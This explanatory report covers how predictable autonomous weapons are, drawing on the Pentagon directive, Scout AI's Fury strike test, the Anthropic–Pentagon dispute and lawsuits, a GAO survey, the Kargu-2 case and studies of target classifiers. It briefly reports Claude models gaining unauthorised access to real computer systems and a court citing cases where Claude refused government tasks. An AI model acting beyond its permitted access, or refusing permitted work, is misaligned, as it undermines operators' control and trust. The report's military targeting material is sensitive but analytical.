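# Uncertainty about what autonomous weapons will do, and whether it should slow their deployment

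## What an autonomous weapon is and what it means to predict one

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. People still build, deploy and activate it, but the machine chooses the particular missile, radar or vehicle to strike. Such weapons have existed for decades, mostly for jobs where a human would be too slow or too far away. Cheap drones and software that recognises objects in camera images have since made many more of them practical. Anyone who has to approve such a weapon needs to know how predictable its behaviour is.

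No treaty defines "autonomous weapon." A United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended without binding rules and allowed two more years for proposals, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The definitions here come from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. They may change soon, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the current title for the head of the Pentagon) 90 days to update the directive. No new text had become public by early December.

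### Who selects the target

The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon can still find possible targets and show them to the operator, track them, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. However advanced its software, such a drone is semi-autonomous if the pilot has already picked the target.

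A "group of targets" here means particular targets, such as a specific formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" describes a class, not a group in this sense, because somebody or something still has to choose which tank to hit. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model makes that choice itself, so it is autonomous.

A weapon can be autonomous even if a human can switch it off. The Department of Defense has a separate term, operator-supervised autonomous weapon, for a system whose operator can step in and end an attack. Such a system is still autonomous because it fires without waiting for the operator.

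The Pentagon's definition doesn't mention AI either. It depends on who chooses the target, whereas the distinction many engineers use has more to do with how hard that choice is to predict. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) distinguishes systems by how the computer reasons. An automated system follows fixed if-then rules and gives the same output for the same input, while an autonomous one makes guesses from probabilities and may respond differently to the same input. A gun that fires by fixed rules is therefore autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but only automated by Chatham House's. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise argues that weapons built on modern AI need rules separate from those for older autonomous weapons.

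### Three systems

Some warships carry a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The crew has seconds to respond, too little time to approve each shot. Radar detects a fast object, a computer checks its speed and course against set criteria, and the gun fires if the object meets them. The crew turns the system on when it expects an attack and can stop it. This is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and its use is fairly limited because it fires at objects rather than people, close to the ship, and for short periods. The Pentagon exempts such defensive systems from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons must pass.

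A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and attacks them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because the operator chooses the search area and the class of target but the munition selects the specific radar. At launch, the operator may not know which radar it will strike or what will be nearby when it does.

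The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is used. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. Used that way, it is semi-autonomous. Events after launch can also make the distinction unclear. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against one formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that a person selected what they hit.

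The newest kind of system puts large AI models in charge of the mission. Scout AI, a California start-up founded in 2024, makes software called Fury for this purpose and showed it publicly in February 2026. Skye Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes what happened at a closed test site in central California:

1. A person entered a command phrase.
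2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) made a plan and gave tasks to smaller models, of around 10 billion parameters, on a ground vehicle and on the drones it carried.
3. Each smaller model sent its own commands to the software that drives the wheels or keeps the drone in the air.
4. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which went after the target, an unarmed truck.
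5. One drone flew into the truck and set off an explosive charge.

An agentic system is software built on a general AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Earlier autonomous vehicles mostly followed flowcharts that engineers had written in advance. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, a commander using Fury can say "find the red vehicle" and leave the method to the software, which may send out another drone as a scout if it can't see the vehicle. Fury's models write the instructions for each machine during the mission, so no engineer has read them beforehand.

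The accounts of the test do not settle whether the system that attacked the truck was an autonomous weapon. Jacobs writes that the strike ran without real-time human intervention. Scout AI's own announcement (2026) describes a commander who approves the plan before Fury executes it, and a human who supervises throughout. Two months later, in a funding announcement, the company described what was apparently the same test as "fully autonomous, end-to-end". These accounts can all be true. Under the directive, the answer depends on whether the commander approved that specific truck as the target or only a description of the kind of truck to look for, and the company's announcement leaves this open.

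The test shows that the system can do the job, but not how often it would succeed or what it would do with two similar trucks and a school bus in view. Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development.

### Reliability, predictability and understandability

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the demands that military AI should do what people expect and do it for reasons they can understand. The first demand is for predictability, which is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. The second is for understandability, which is how well people can tell why a system did what it did. Holland Michel treats both as matters of degree and asks what level of each a particular use of a weapon requires.

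Reliability differs from predictability. It is how often a system does its job under stated conditions. *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes the same distinction, with reliability measuring how often a system fails and predictability concerning how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The ICRC sees reliability as a problem for every complex machine, and predictability as a special difficulty of autonomous ones.

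Suppose a weapon's reliability is 98%, meaning that over the long run it hits its intended target 98 times in 100. If engineers find that the misses all happen when a low sun shines into the camera, the weapon is predictable as well as reliable, and a commander can avoid those conditions by waiting an hour or attacking from the other side.

Suppose instead that nobody can say which two shots will miss. The reliability is still 98%. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 shots is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and in 50 shots it is about 64%. A planner can use these figures to decide how many spare munitions to bring, but cannot ensure that the shots fired near a hospital will hit, because nothing identifies the misses beforehand.

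Armies already accept some unpredictability in artillery, since gunners can't say where a given shell will land. But shells scatter in a known pattern, with most landing near the aim point and fewer and fewer further out, so a gunner can keep a safe distance from a building. A weapon that selects its own target can select the wrong one anywhere in the area it searches. Its hit rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a drone that dives into an empty field and one that homes in on an ambulance each count as one miss.

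The words "under stated conditions" matter as well. A weapon that misses whenever there is snow on the target could still have the 98% hit rate if only two of the 100 shots behind that figure were fired at snow-covered targets. In a winter campaign where half the targets have snow on them, the same weapon would hit 50 times in 100. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a related argument against critics who call these weapons too unreliable to be lawful, which is that reliability is not a simple measure because it depends on the context and the user. The argument is good, but it counts equally against a manufacturer who advertises a single high figure.

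People can sometimes predict what a system will do without understanding how it works. A handler may know exactly when a sniffer dog will sit down without knowing how the dog tells explosives from soap. The reverse is also possible, since anyone who has learned some mechanics understands why a die lands as it does but can't predict the next throw. The ICRC draws a similar distinction between two senses of predictability. The narrow sense, which is close to understandability, means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and the broad sense means knowing the outcome.

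Understanding a system matters most after something has gone wrong. If the ship's gun fires at a friendly aircraft, an engineer can go through the recorded data and find, say, that the aircraft crossed a speed threshold in the rules. The engineer can then change the threshold and say which future cases the change affects. If a system like Fury picks the wrong truck, the cause lies somewhere in billions of numbers that no person wrote. The developers can retrain the model on more pictures of trucks, but it is much harder for them to show that they have removed the cause and not just the error they saw. The Department of Defense requires technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and a set of if-then rules meets that requirement far more easily than a large model does.

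### Verification, validation and operational testing

Before a weapon is used in war, its developers and future users check it in several ways. Verification is checking that it meets its written specification, and validation is checking that it does what its users need in real conditions.

A weapon can meet its specification (verification) and still not do what its users need (validation). Suppose a specification requires the software to recognise a certain tank in 95 of 100 daylight photographs taken from 500 metres. The software recognises 96, so it passes verification. But in the field, the enemy hides tanks under netting and parks them beside farm machinery, and the software cannot tell a tank from a harvester. The fault lies in the specification, which didn't cover these conditions, and not in the programming. This problem is worse for software that learns from examples, because developers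 use learning when they can't fully describe what a tank looks like.

Operational testing is testing by ordinary military users under conditions as close to combat as practicable. A company's filmed demonstration can't replace it. It also differs from developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still changing the design. The engineers know which situations the system handles badly and may avoid them without noticing. A tired crew with two weeks of training won't avoid them, and neither will an opposing team with orders to jam and deceive the weapon. Testing several machines and crews together may also bring out emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of parts and can't be predicted from any one of them.

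A Department of Defense directive requires verification, validation, and developmental and operational testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The directive does not set a numerical threshold for sufficient confidence.

### The decision

Someone then has to use the results to decide whether to wait, field the weapon with restrictions, or field it without them. Fielding means giving a weapon to forces for use in operations rather than trials. The Pentagon counts prototypes too, so a small batch of prototypes sent to the front for use in combat has been fielded.

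Delaying deployment allows time for more tests or a better design. Meanwhile, forces fight with the weapons they have, which may be less accurate or may put more of their own people in danger. Restrictions can confine a weapon to situations that its developers understand, such as a stretch of open sea, certain hours or one class of target, or can require an operator to confirm every attack. Restrictions also have drawbacks. For example, a drone that must ask for confirmation needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

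The Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never engaging targets. The acceptable level depends on the use. A gun that stops 98 missiles in 100 is worth having on a ship far out at sea, where a stray burst falls into the water and the ship might otherwise be lost. If a munition that searches for vehicles over a town has the same success rate, the official has to consider what it will hit the other two times in 100.

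## Establishing who is uncertain, and about what

An official who has to approve a weapon may hear that nobody knows how it will behave. That can mean the engineers have not measured how often the software mistakes a harvester for a tank, or that they have but the military has not seen the results. It can also mean that a drone has already attacked people and nobody will say whether a person chose the target. More testing helps only if the error rate has not been measured, since in the other two cases somebody may already have the answer.

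### Speakers and what they can see

Developers, military buyers, operators and outside investigators all report uncertainty about autonomous weapons. They may be unsure what a system can do, how often it fails, how it acts in new conditions, or what it did in a past attack. Each group sees a different part of the evidence and has reasons to sound more or less sure than it is.

| Speaker | Usually sees | Usually does not see | Reasons to sound sure | Reasons to sound unsure |
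|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, training data, its own tests | How forces use the system in the field | Sales and investment | Avoiding blame, or a reputation for caution |
| Military buyer | Its own tests, the planned missions | The inside of a supplier's software | Defending a purchase or a schedule | Bargaining with a supplier, or asking for a test budget |
| Operator | One system in daily use | Training data, results from other units | Pressure to carry out the mission | Avoiding blame for a bad strike |
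| Outside investigator | Wreckage, video, witnesses, published documents | Flight logs, the operator's commands | A firm finding attracts attention | A wrong accusation damages credibility |

A statement that costs its speaker money generally deserves more weight than one that earns the speaker money, though having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false.

Operators say the least in public, although their uncertainty may matter most when a weapon is used. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members will decide when to use AI systems, and so need to understand where a system stops working well and when not to defer to it. A developer's list of a system's weaknesses is of little use if operators never see it.

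### Anthropic's refusal

The best-documented case of a developer admitting doubt is that of Anthropic, a US company. Its AI model, Claude, is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, analyse documents and, if connected to other software, carry out tasks by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

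In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable models of the day, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He also argued that without proper oversight such weapons can't be trusted to show the critical judgement of professional troops, and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet.

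He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they may prove critical to national defence, and he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

These reasons concern different unknowns. The first is about how often the model fails and what it does in unfamiliar situations. In an email of 15 January to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, Amodei had traced the proposed limits to Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". (An edge case is an unusual situation at the limits of what the designers planned for.) The missing guardrails are procedures and controls around the weapon, which a better model would not supply.

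Amodei's statement about reliability is also limited to weapons run by models like Claude. Anyone assessing Scout AI's Fury, which puts large general models in charge of a mission, should take it seriously. It is of almost no help in assessing the ship's gun or the Harpy, the Israeli munition that homes in on radars, because both date from long before such models.

According to the court record, Anthropic based its view on training and testing Claude. It knew little about military use, because it can't read Pentagon users' prompts or see the risk scores that the government version of Claude records for them. It was therefore well placed to judge how Claude misreads a situation, but had little basis for estimating how often a weapon run by Claude would hit the wrong target.

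Amodei's statement contains no failure rate, no description of a test in which Claude picked targets, and no level of performance that would change his mind. It also covers every frontier model, including competitors' models, which he knows less well than his own company's. So it is an informed expert's judgement, and an official can't use it in a calculation as if it were a measurement.

Anthropic had interests both in refusing and in agreeing. Its refusal endangered a large contract and risked angering the government, which suggests that its doubt was sincere. But Anthropic also presents itself as the careful AI company, and it told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the terms banned lethal autonomous warfare long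 before any public dispute.

### The Pentagon's reply

Amodei had raised the question of whether Claude was reliable, but in the court record Pentagon officials argued mostly about who should decide what it was safe for. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account of the February meeting the government did not dispute, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

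Other vendors' silence is weak evidence that their models are dependable. A vendor may raise no concerns because it has tested its model thoroughly and found it dependable, because it hasn't tested it, or because it has found problems but wants the contract. OpenAI, a rival developer, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. An official can learn from that deal what terms OpenAI accepted, but not how well its models choose targets.

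Michael set out the Pentagon's own uncertainty in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting where, as he recalled it, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

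A commander has good reason to worry about that last point, because it's hard to plan an operation around software if an unusual use requires a phone call to the supplier. But this uncertainty is about a company and its contract, so testing the software on pictures of tanks wouldn't reduce it.

The court found less support for the technical claims. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model is static, so it doesn't get worse by itself, and a new version has to replace the old one completely. Before each replacement, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers run their own evaluations, comparing the model's responses to realistic prompts with earlier results and with human answers. The government didn't explain in its record why those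 tests would miss drift or hidden biases.

A static model can still surprise its users because the battlefield changes. But the static design rules out one kind of surprise Michael had described, in which the Pentagon is using a different model from the one it tested.

The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. If Claude's inner workings are no harder to inspect than those of its competitors, the Pentagon would still need to address Amodei's doubts about reliability for whichever model replaced Claude.

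### Contracts and courts

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. In early March, the Pentagon used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from hiring the company as a subcontractor.

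Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. In California, it won a temporary order and then, on 27 August, a final ruling that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticism. Judge Lin did not rule on whether Claude was ready for weapons. In the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she called the safety disagreement a public policy question that was "not for this Court to answer". The accompanying order by Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to move to another supplier.

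The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes the different result in the California case to the wording of the laws involved. The law in California concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The majority wrote that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain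 risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the majority, unlike Amodei, feared that Claude might refuse to do what the military asked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited cases in which the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The California record describes one such case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

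Amodei was concerned that a model would accept an order and carry it out on the wrong target. An official has to check for this separately from the risk that a model will refuse an order. A developer can make refusals rarer by training a model to comply more readily, but that doesn't help it tell a school bus from a troop carrier. The training may even remove a safeguard against mistaken orders.

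The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, adds that the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

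Michael also said in that interview that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The dispute in the court record is narrower, with only the two exclusions left. Amodei had listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. Michael may have had other terms in mind, but the interview alone would give readers an exaggerated idea of what Anthropic had refused.

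### Whether Anthropic has changed its mind

Amodei wrote in February 2026 about what AI could do "today", and models have improved since. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that several federal agencies started using it or prepared to. But by early December, the company had not published a revised judgement on autonomous weapons. After the September ruling, it said it remained confident in its position, but it was talking about the lawsuit.

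Greater capability doesn't settle the matter. The Anthropic web page that carries Amodei's February statement also refers to three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. None was a weapons test, but they show that a more capable model can still act in ways its developer did not intend, and that the developer may have to investigate afterwards to learn why.

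An official should therefore treat the February statement as an opinion about models that have since been replaced. It's a good reason to demand tests of the current model, but it can't replace them. Amodei named no standard that a model would have to meet, so nobody outside the company can work out whether a newer one would satisfy him.

### What ten Pentagon projects reported

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the military similar questions. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its guidance on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, and asked each about one AI project.

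Six of the ten officials who responded said that their teams had identified risks in using their project "in an operational environment", and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other four had identified no operational risks and the other seven expected continuous monitoring. Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI guidelines.

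The ten projects include software that recognises targets automatically, agentic AI, and tools for processing surveillance or helping with tactical decisions. Not all of them are weapons, and even target recognition software may only highlight objects on an analyst's screen. The published answers do not show how many of the ten, if any, would count as autonomous weapons.

A team that discovers that its camera fails in low sun has identified a risk and knows more about its system than it did before. Having identified risks therefore doesn't mean that nobody understands the six projects. The four teams that reported no risks may have safer software, or a project at an early stage, or they may not have looked hard enough, so "no" is not obviously the better answer to this question.

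The three "don't know" answers are more troubling, although they concern a monitoring plan and not the system's behaviour. Monitoring lets a buyer find out that conditions in the field differ from those in the tests. If someone records every shot from the weapon that hits 98% of the time in tests but only 50% in a snowy campaign, the drop will be obvious within a few dozen shots. Without those records, the 98% figure may stay in the planning documents all winter.

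Some respondents wrote about something closer to real ignorance of how a system works. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said that the tools for applying the guidelines were not available on classified systems. In the Air Force case, the supplier may well know what the buyer doesn't. If so, the buyer's best remedy is a contract that requires the supplier to hand over its test results and a description of its training data.

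The officials were reporting on their own projects to GAO, which reports to Congress, so they had good reason to claim that everything was in order. That makes their admissions more believable than their reassurances. An official gains nothing by saying "I don't know whether we will monitor this," but can easily promise to do it. GAO has an interest too, since its job is to find weaknesses in management. The published results cover procedures and plans, and include no measurements of how often any of the systems fail.

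The sample is also small. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so the survey's ten projects were less than 3% of the total. GAO did not choose them at random and warned against generalising from them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon told every part of the department to speed up AI adoption in its January 2026 strategy, though the project summaries were current to March 2026. The survey establishes that some Pentagon AI projects have no monitoring plan, and that the people in charge of them will say so when asked, but it does not establish that 30% of all the department's AI projects lack one.

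The Pentagon office that could help close those gaps had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, Military Times reports. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that they had problems during this break that collaboration could have helped with. The guidelines are also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the document behind them is "a memo, right, at the end of the day". The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

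### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Anthropic and the Pentagon's project teams were uncertain about the future, but the most famous dispute over an autonomous weapon is about past events in Libya. It involves the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In 2020, forces on the side of Libya's internationally recognised government used Turkish drones against the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander who had tried to capture the capital, Tripoli.

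In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo there, reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, an ability it called "fire, forget and find".

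News outlets around the world reported this as possibly the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people. But the panel did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 had chosen the target, or identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. It wrote that the weapon was programmed to be able to attack without a connection, which does not establish that it had done so.

The missing data connection doesn't show whether the attack was autonomous either. If an operator picks out a truck on the screen and the radio link fails before the drone hits it, the attack is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the drone to a stretch of road, programmed to attack any truck it finds, the attack is autonomous. The drone doesn't need a connection in its final seconds in either case. The panel's word "find" suggests the second case, while "remotely engaged" suggests, if anything, the first.

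STM denied that its drone had acted alone. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. But the company's marketing had advertised autonomous operation and machine learning to process images. His statement and the marketing are compatible if the autonomy covered only flying and tracking, with a person choosing the target, or if the drone had a fully autonomous mode that STM preferred not to discuss.

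STM knew better than anyone what the software it shipped could do, but not necessarily how crews in Libya had used it. It had advertised the weapon as "autonomous" to attract buyers, but after the panel's report that word linked the company to a broken arms embargo and to headlines about killer robots. Both the advertising and the later denial suited the company's interests at the time, so both deserve some scepticism.

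The panel had less reason to slant its account, but its main job was to find out who had broken the embargo. For that, it only had to show that a Kargu-2 had reached Libya, which it could do with wreckage. It did not need evidence of whether a person had chosen each target, because that made no difference to the embargo.

No other outsider could have answered it from what was left on the ground either. A drone dives the same way and leaves the same fragments whether a person aimed it or it aimed itself, and a witness can't see whether somebody pressed a button several kilometres away. The useful evidence would be a recording of the operator's screen, the log of commands sent to the drone, and the exact software it carried. The drone is destroyed when it explodes, so any surviving record would probably be with the people who launched it, and they have never published one.

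The Libyan case is therefore poor evidence either that autonomous weapons are unpredictable or that they work. The people who launched the drones presumably knew how they had used them, but the rest of the world still doesn't. An official can fairly easily prevent such uncertainty in future cases by requiring that the ground equipment record who or what selected each target, and that somebody keep the recordings.

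### Developers who report success

Some developers have claimed what STM denied. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had begun to find and attack Russian targets by itself, on a small scale. Saker was in a good position to know, but it was also selling the drone to a country at war, so it had a commercial reason to make the claim. Even if the claim is accurate, it establishes only that such attacks took place, not how many the company attempted, how many hit the right vehicle, or what the others hit.

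Scout AI's public statements about Fury should be read in the same way. The company's estimate that the system needed at least another year of development is probably more informative than its demonstration strike, since a start-up looking for military customers has little to gain from saying that its product isn't ready.

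## Finding what can make a single weapon behave unexpectedly

Another year of development helps only if the developer spends it on the right problem. An autonomous weapon may recognise targets by the wrong features, its training may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, its output may vary from one run to the next, or its software may have changed since the tests. These faults need different remedies. More pictures of tanks, for example, help only with recognising tanks. All these faults can appear in a single weapon operating alone, while other surprises arise when a weapon interacts with other machines or its own operators.

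### Recognising targets by the wrong features

A classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of several categories, such as "tank" or "truck". Developers show it thousands of labelled images, and training adjusts its parameters until its answers match the labels. Nothing in this process makes the program rely on the same features a person would. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on grass and most of the trucks on tarmac, the program can learn to tell them apart by the ground instead of the gun. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It works on test images from the same places but fails when a tank is on a road.

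That failure results from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a learned system was trained or tested and the conditions in which it is used. New terrain, new weather, or an enemy's use of netting or plywood decoys can cause it.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how far classifiers rely on shortcuts in synthetic aperture radar images, which show the ground through cloud and darkness. Researchers have compared such classifiers for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a thin frame of ground without the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on the frames. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

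Shaya then used a newer image set with 40 types of civilian vehicle. The networks were trained on images taken on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images of the same types around factories, in towns and in woodland. Some networks received whole images, others only a square around the vehicle, and others only what lay outside the square. Random guessing would be correct about 2.5% of the time.

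| What the network saw | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The networks did better on new scenes when the background was removed, so the background had been causing some of their errors. But it explains only part of the collapse in accuracy, because networks shown just the vehicle still got about seven images in ten wrong. (The square they were shown was larger than most vehicles, so it also included some ground.) A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8% on whole images of the new scenes.

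Accuracy also depended on the angle of view. Networks trained at a single angle were 83–89% accurate on new images from that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. A radar system can determine its own viewing angle, so Shaya suggests passing an image to a human analyst whenever that angle is far from those used in training. This safeguard is easy to add, but an autonomous weapon with no radio link would have to hold fire instead.

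These were research networks, and a military supplier with secret data may do better. But evidence from military vehicles supports the same conclusion. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector at the Dutch research institute TNO on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. On a 100-point measure that combines naming a vehicle correctly with locating it, the detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles covered by foliage, netting or special coatings. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still plainly visible in the close-up photographs, and the detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart.

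Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to copies of the training photographs. This raised the score to 69.9, although the detector had never trained on a real camouflaged vehicle. Developers can therefore prepare for a shift they expect, but doing so here recovered less than half of the lost score.

Bad weather has had a similar effect on a system in military use. Maven, the Pentagon's software for combining surveillance data and proposing targets, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Air Force Times took these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may not describe the current version.

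The clearest sign that a classifier relies on a shortcut is that it still scores well after developers remove the target from the images. Developers can also group the images it gets wrong by what they share, such as smoke or snow. This is slow by hand, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether models that link images with text can find such groups of errors among pictures of military vehicles.

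### What a confidence score means

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. A commander might let a weapon attack only when the score is at least 0.9, and expect at most one attack in ten to hit the wrong thing. That expectation is justified only if the scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the answers are right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a calibrated detector is right about 80% of the time when its score is 0.8.

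A network's scores don't start out matching how often it is right. A typical network first calculates a raw number for each category, say 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for harvester. A standard formula then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. For "tank" this gives 148.4 / (148.4 + 7.4 + 2.7), or about 94%. The calculation doesn't use any record of how often the network has been right. If the camera is pointed at a fire engine, the formula still divides 100% among tank, truck and harvester, and most of it may go to "tank".

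To calibrate a classifier, developers run it on images with known answers and compare its scores with how often it is right. If it is right on only 700 of 1,000 images that it scored near 0.9, they can rescale those scores to 0.7. But the correction is based on those 1,000 images, so distribution shift can undo it.

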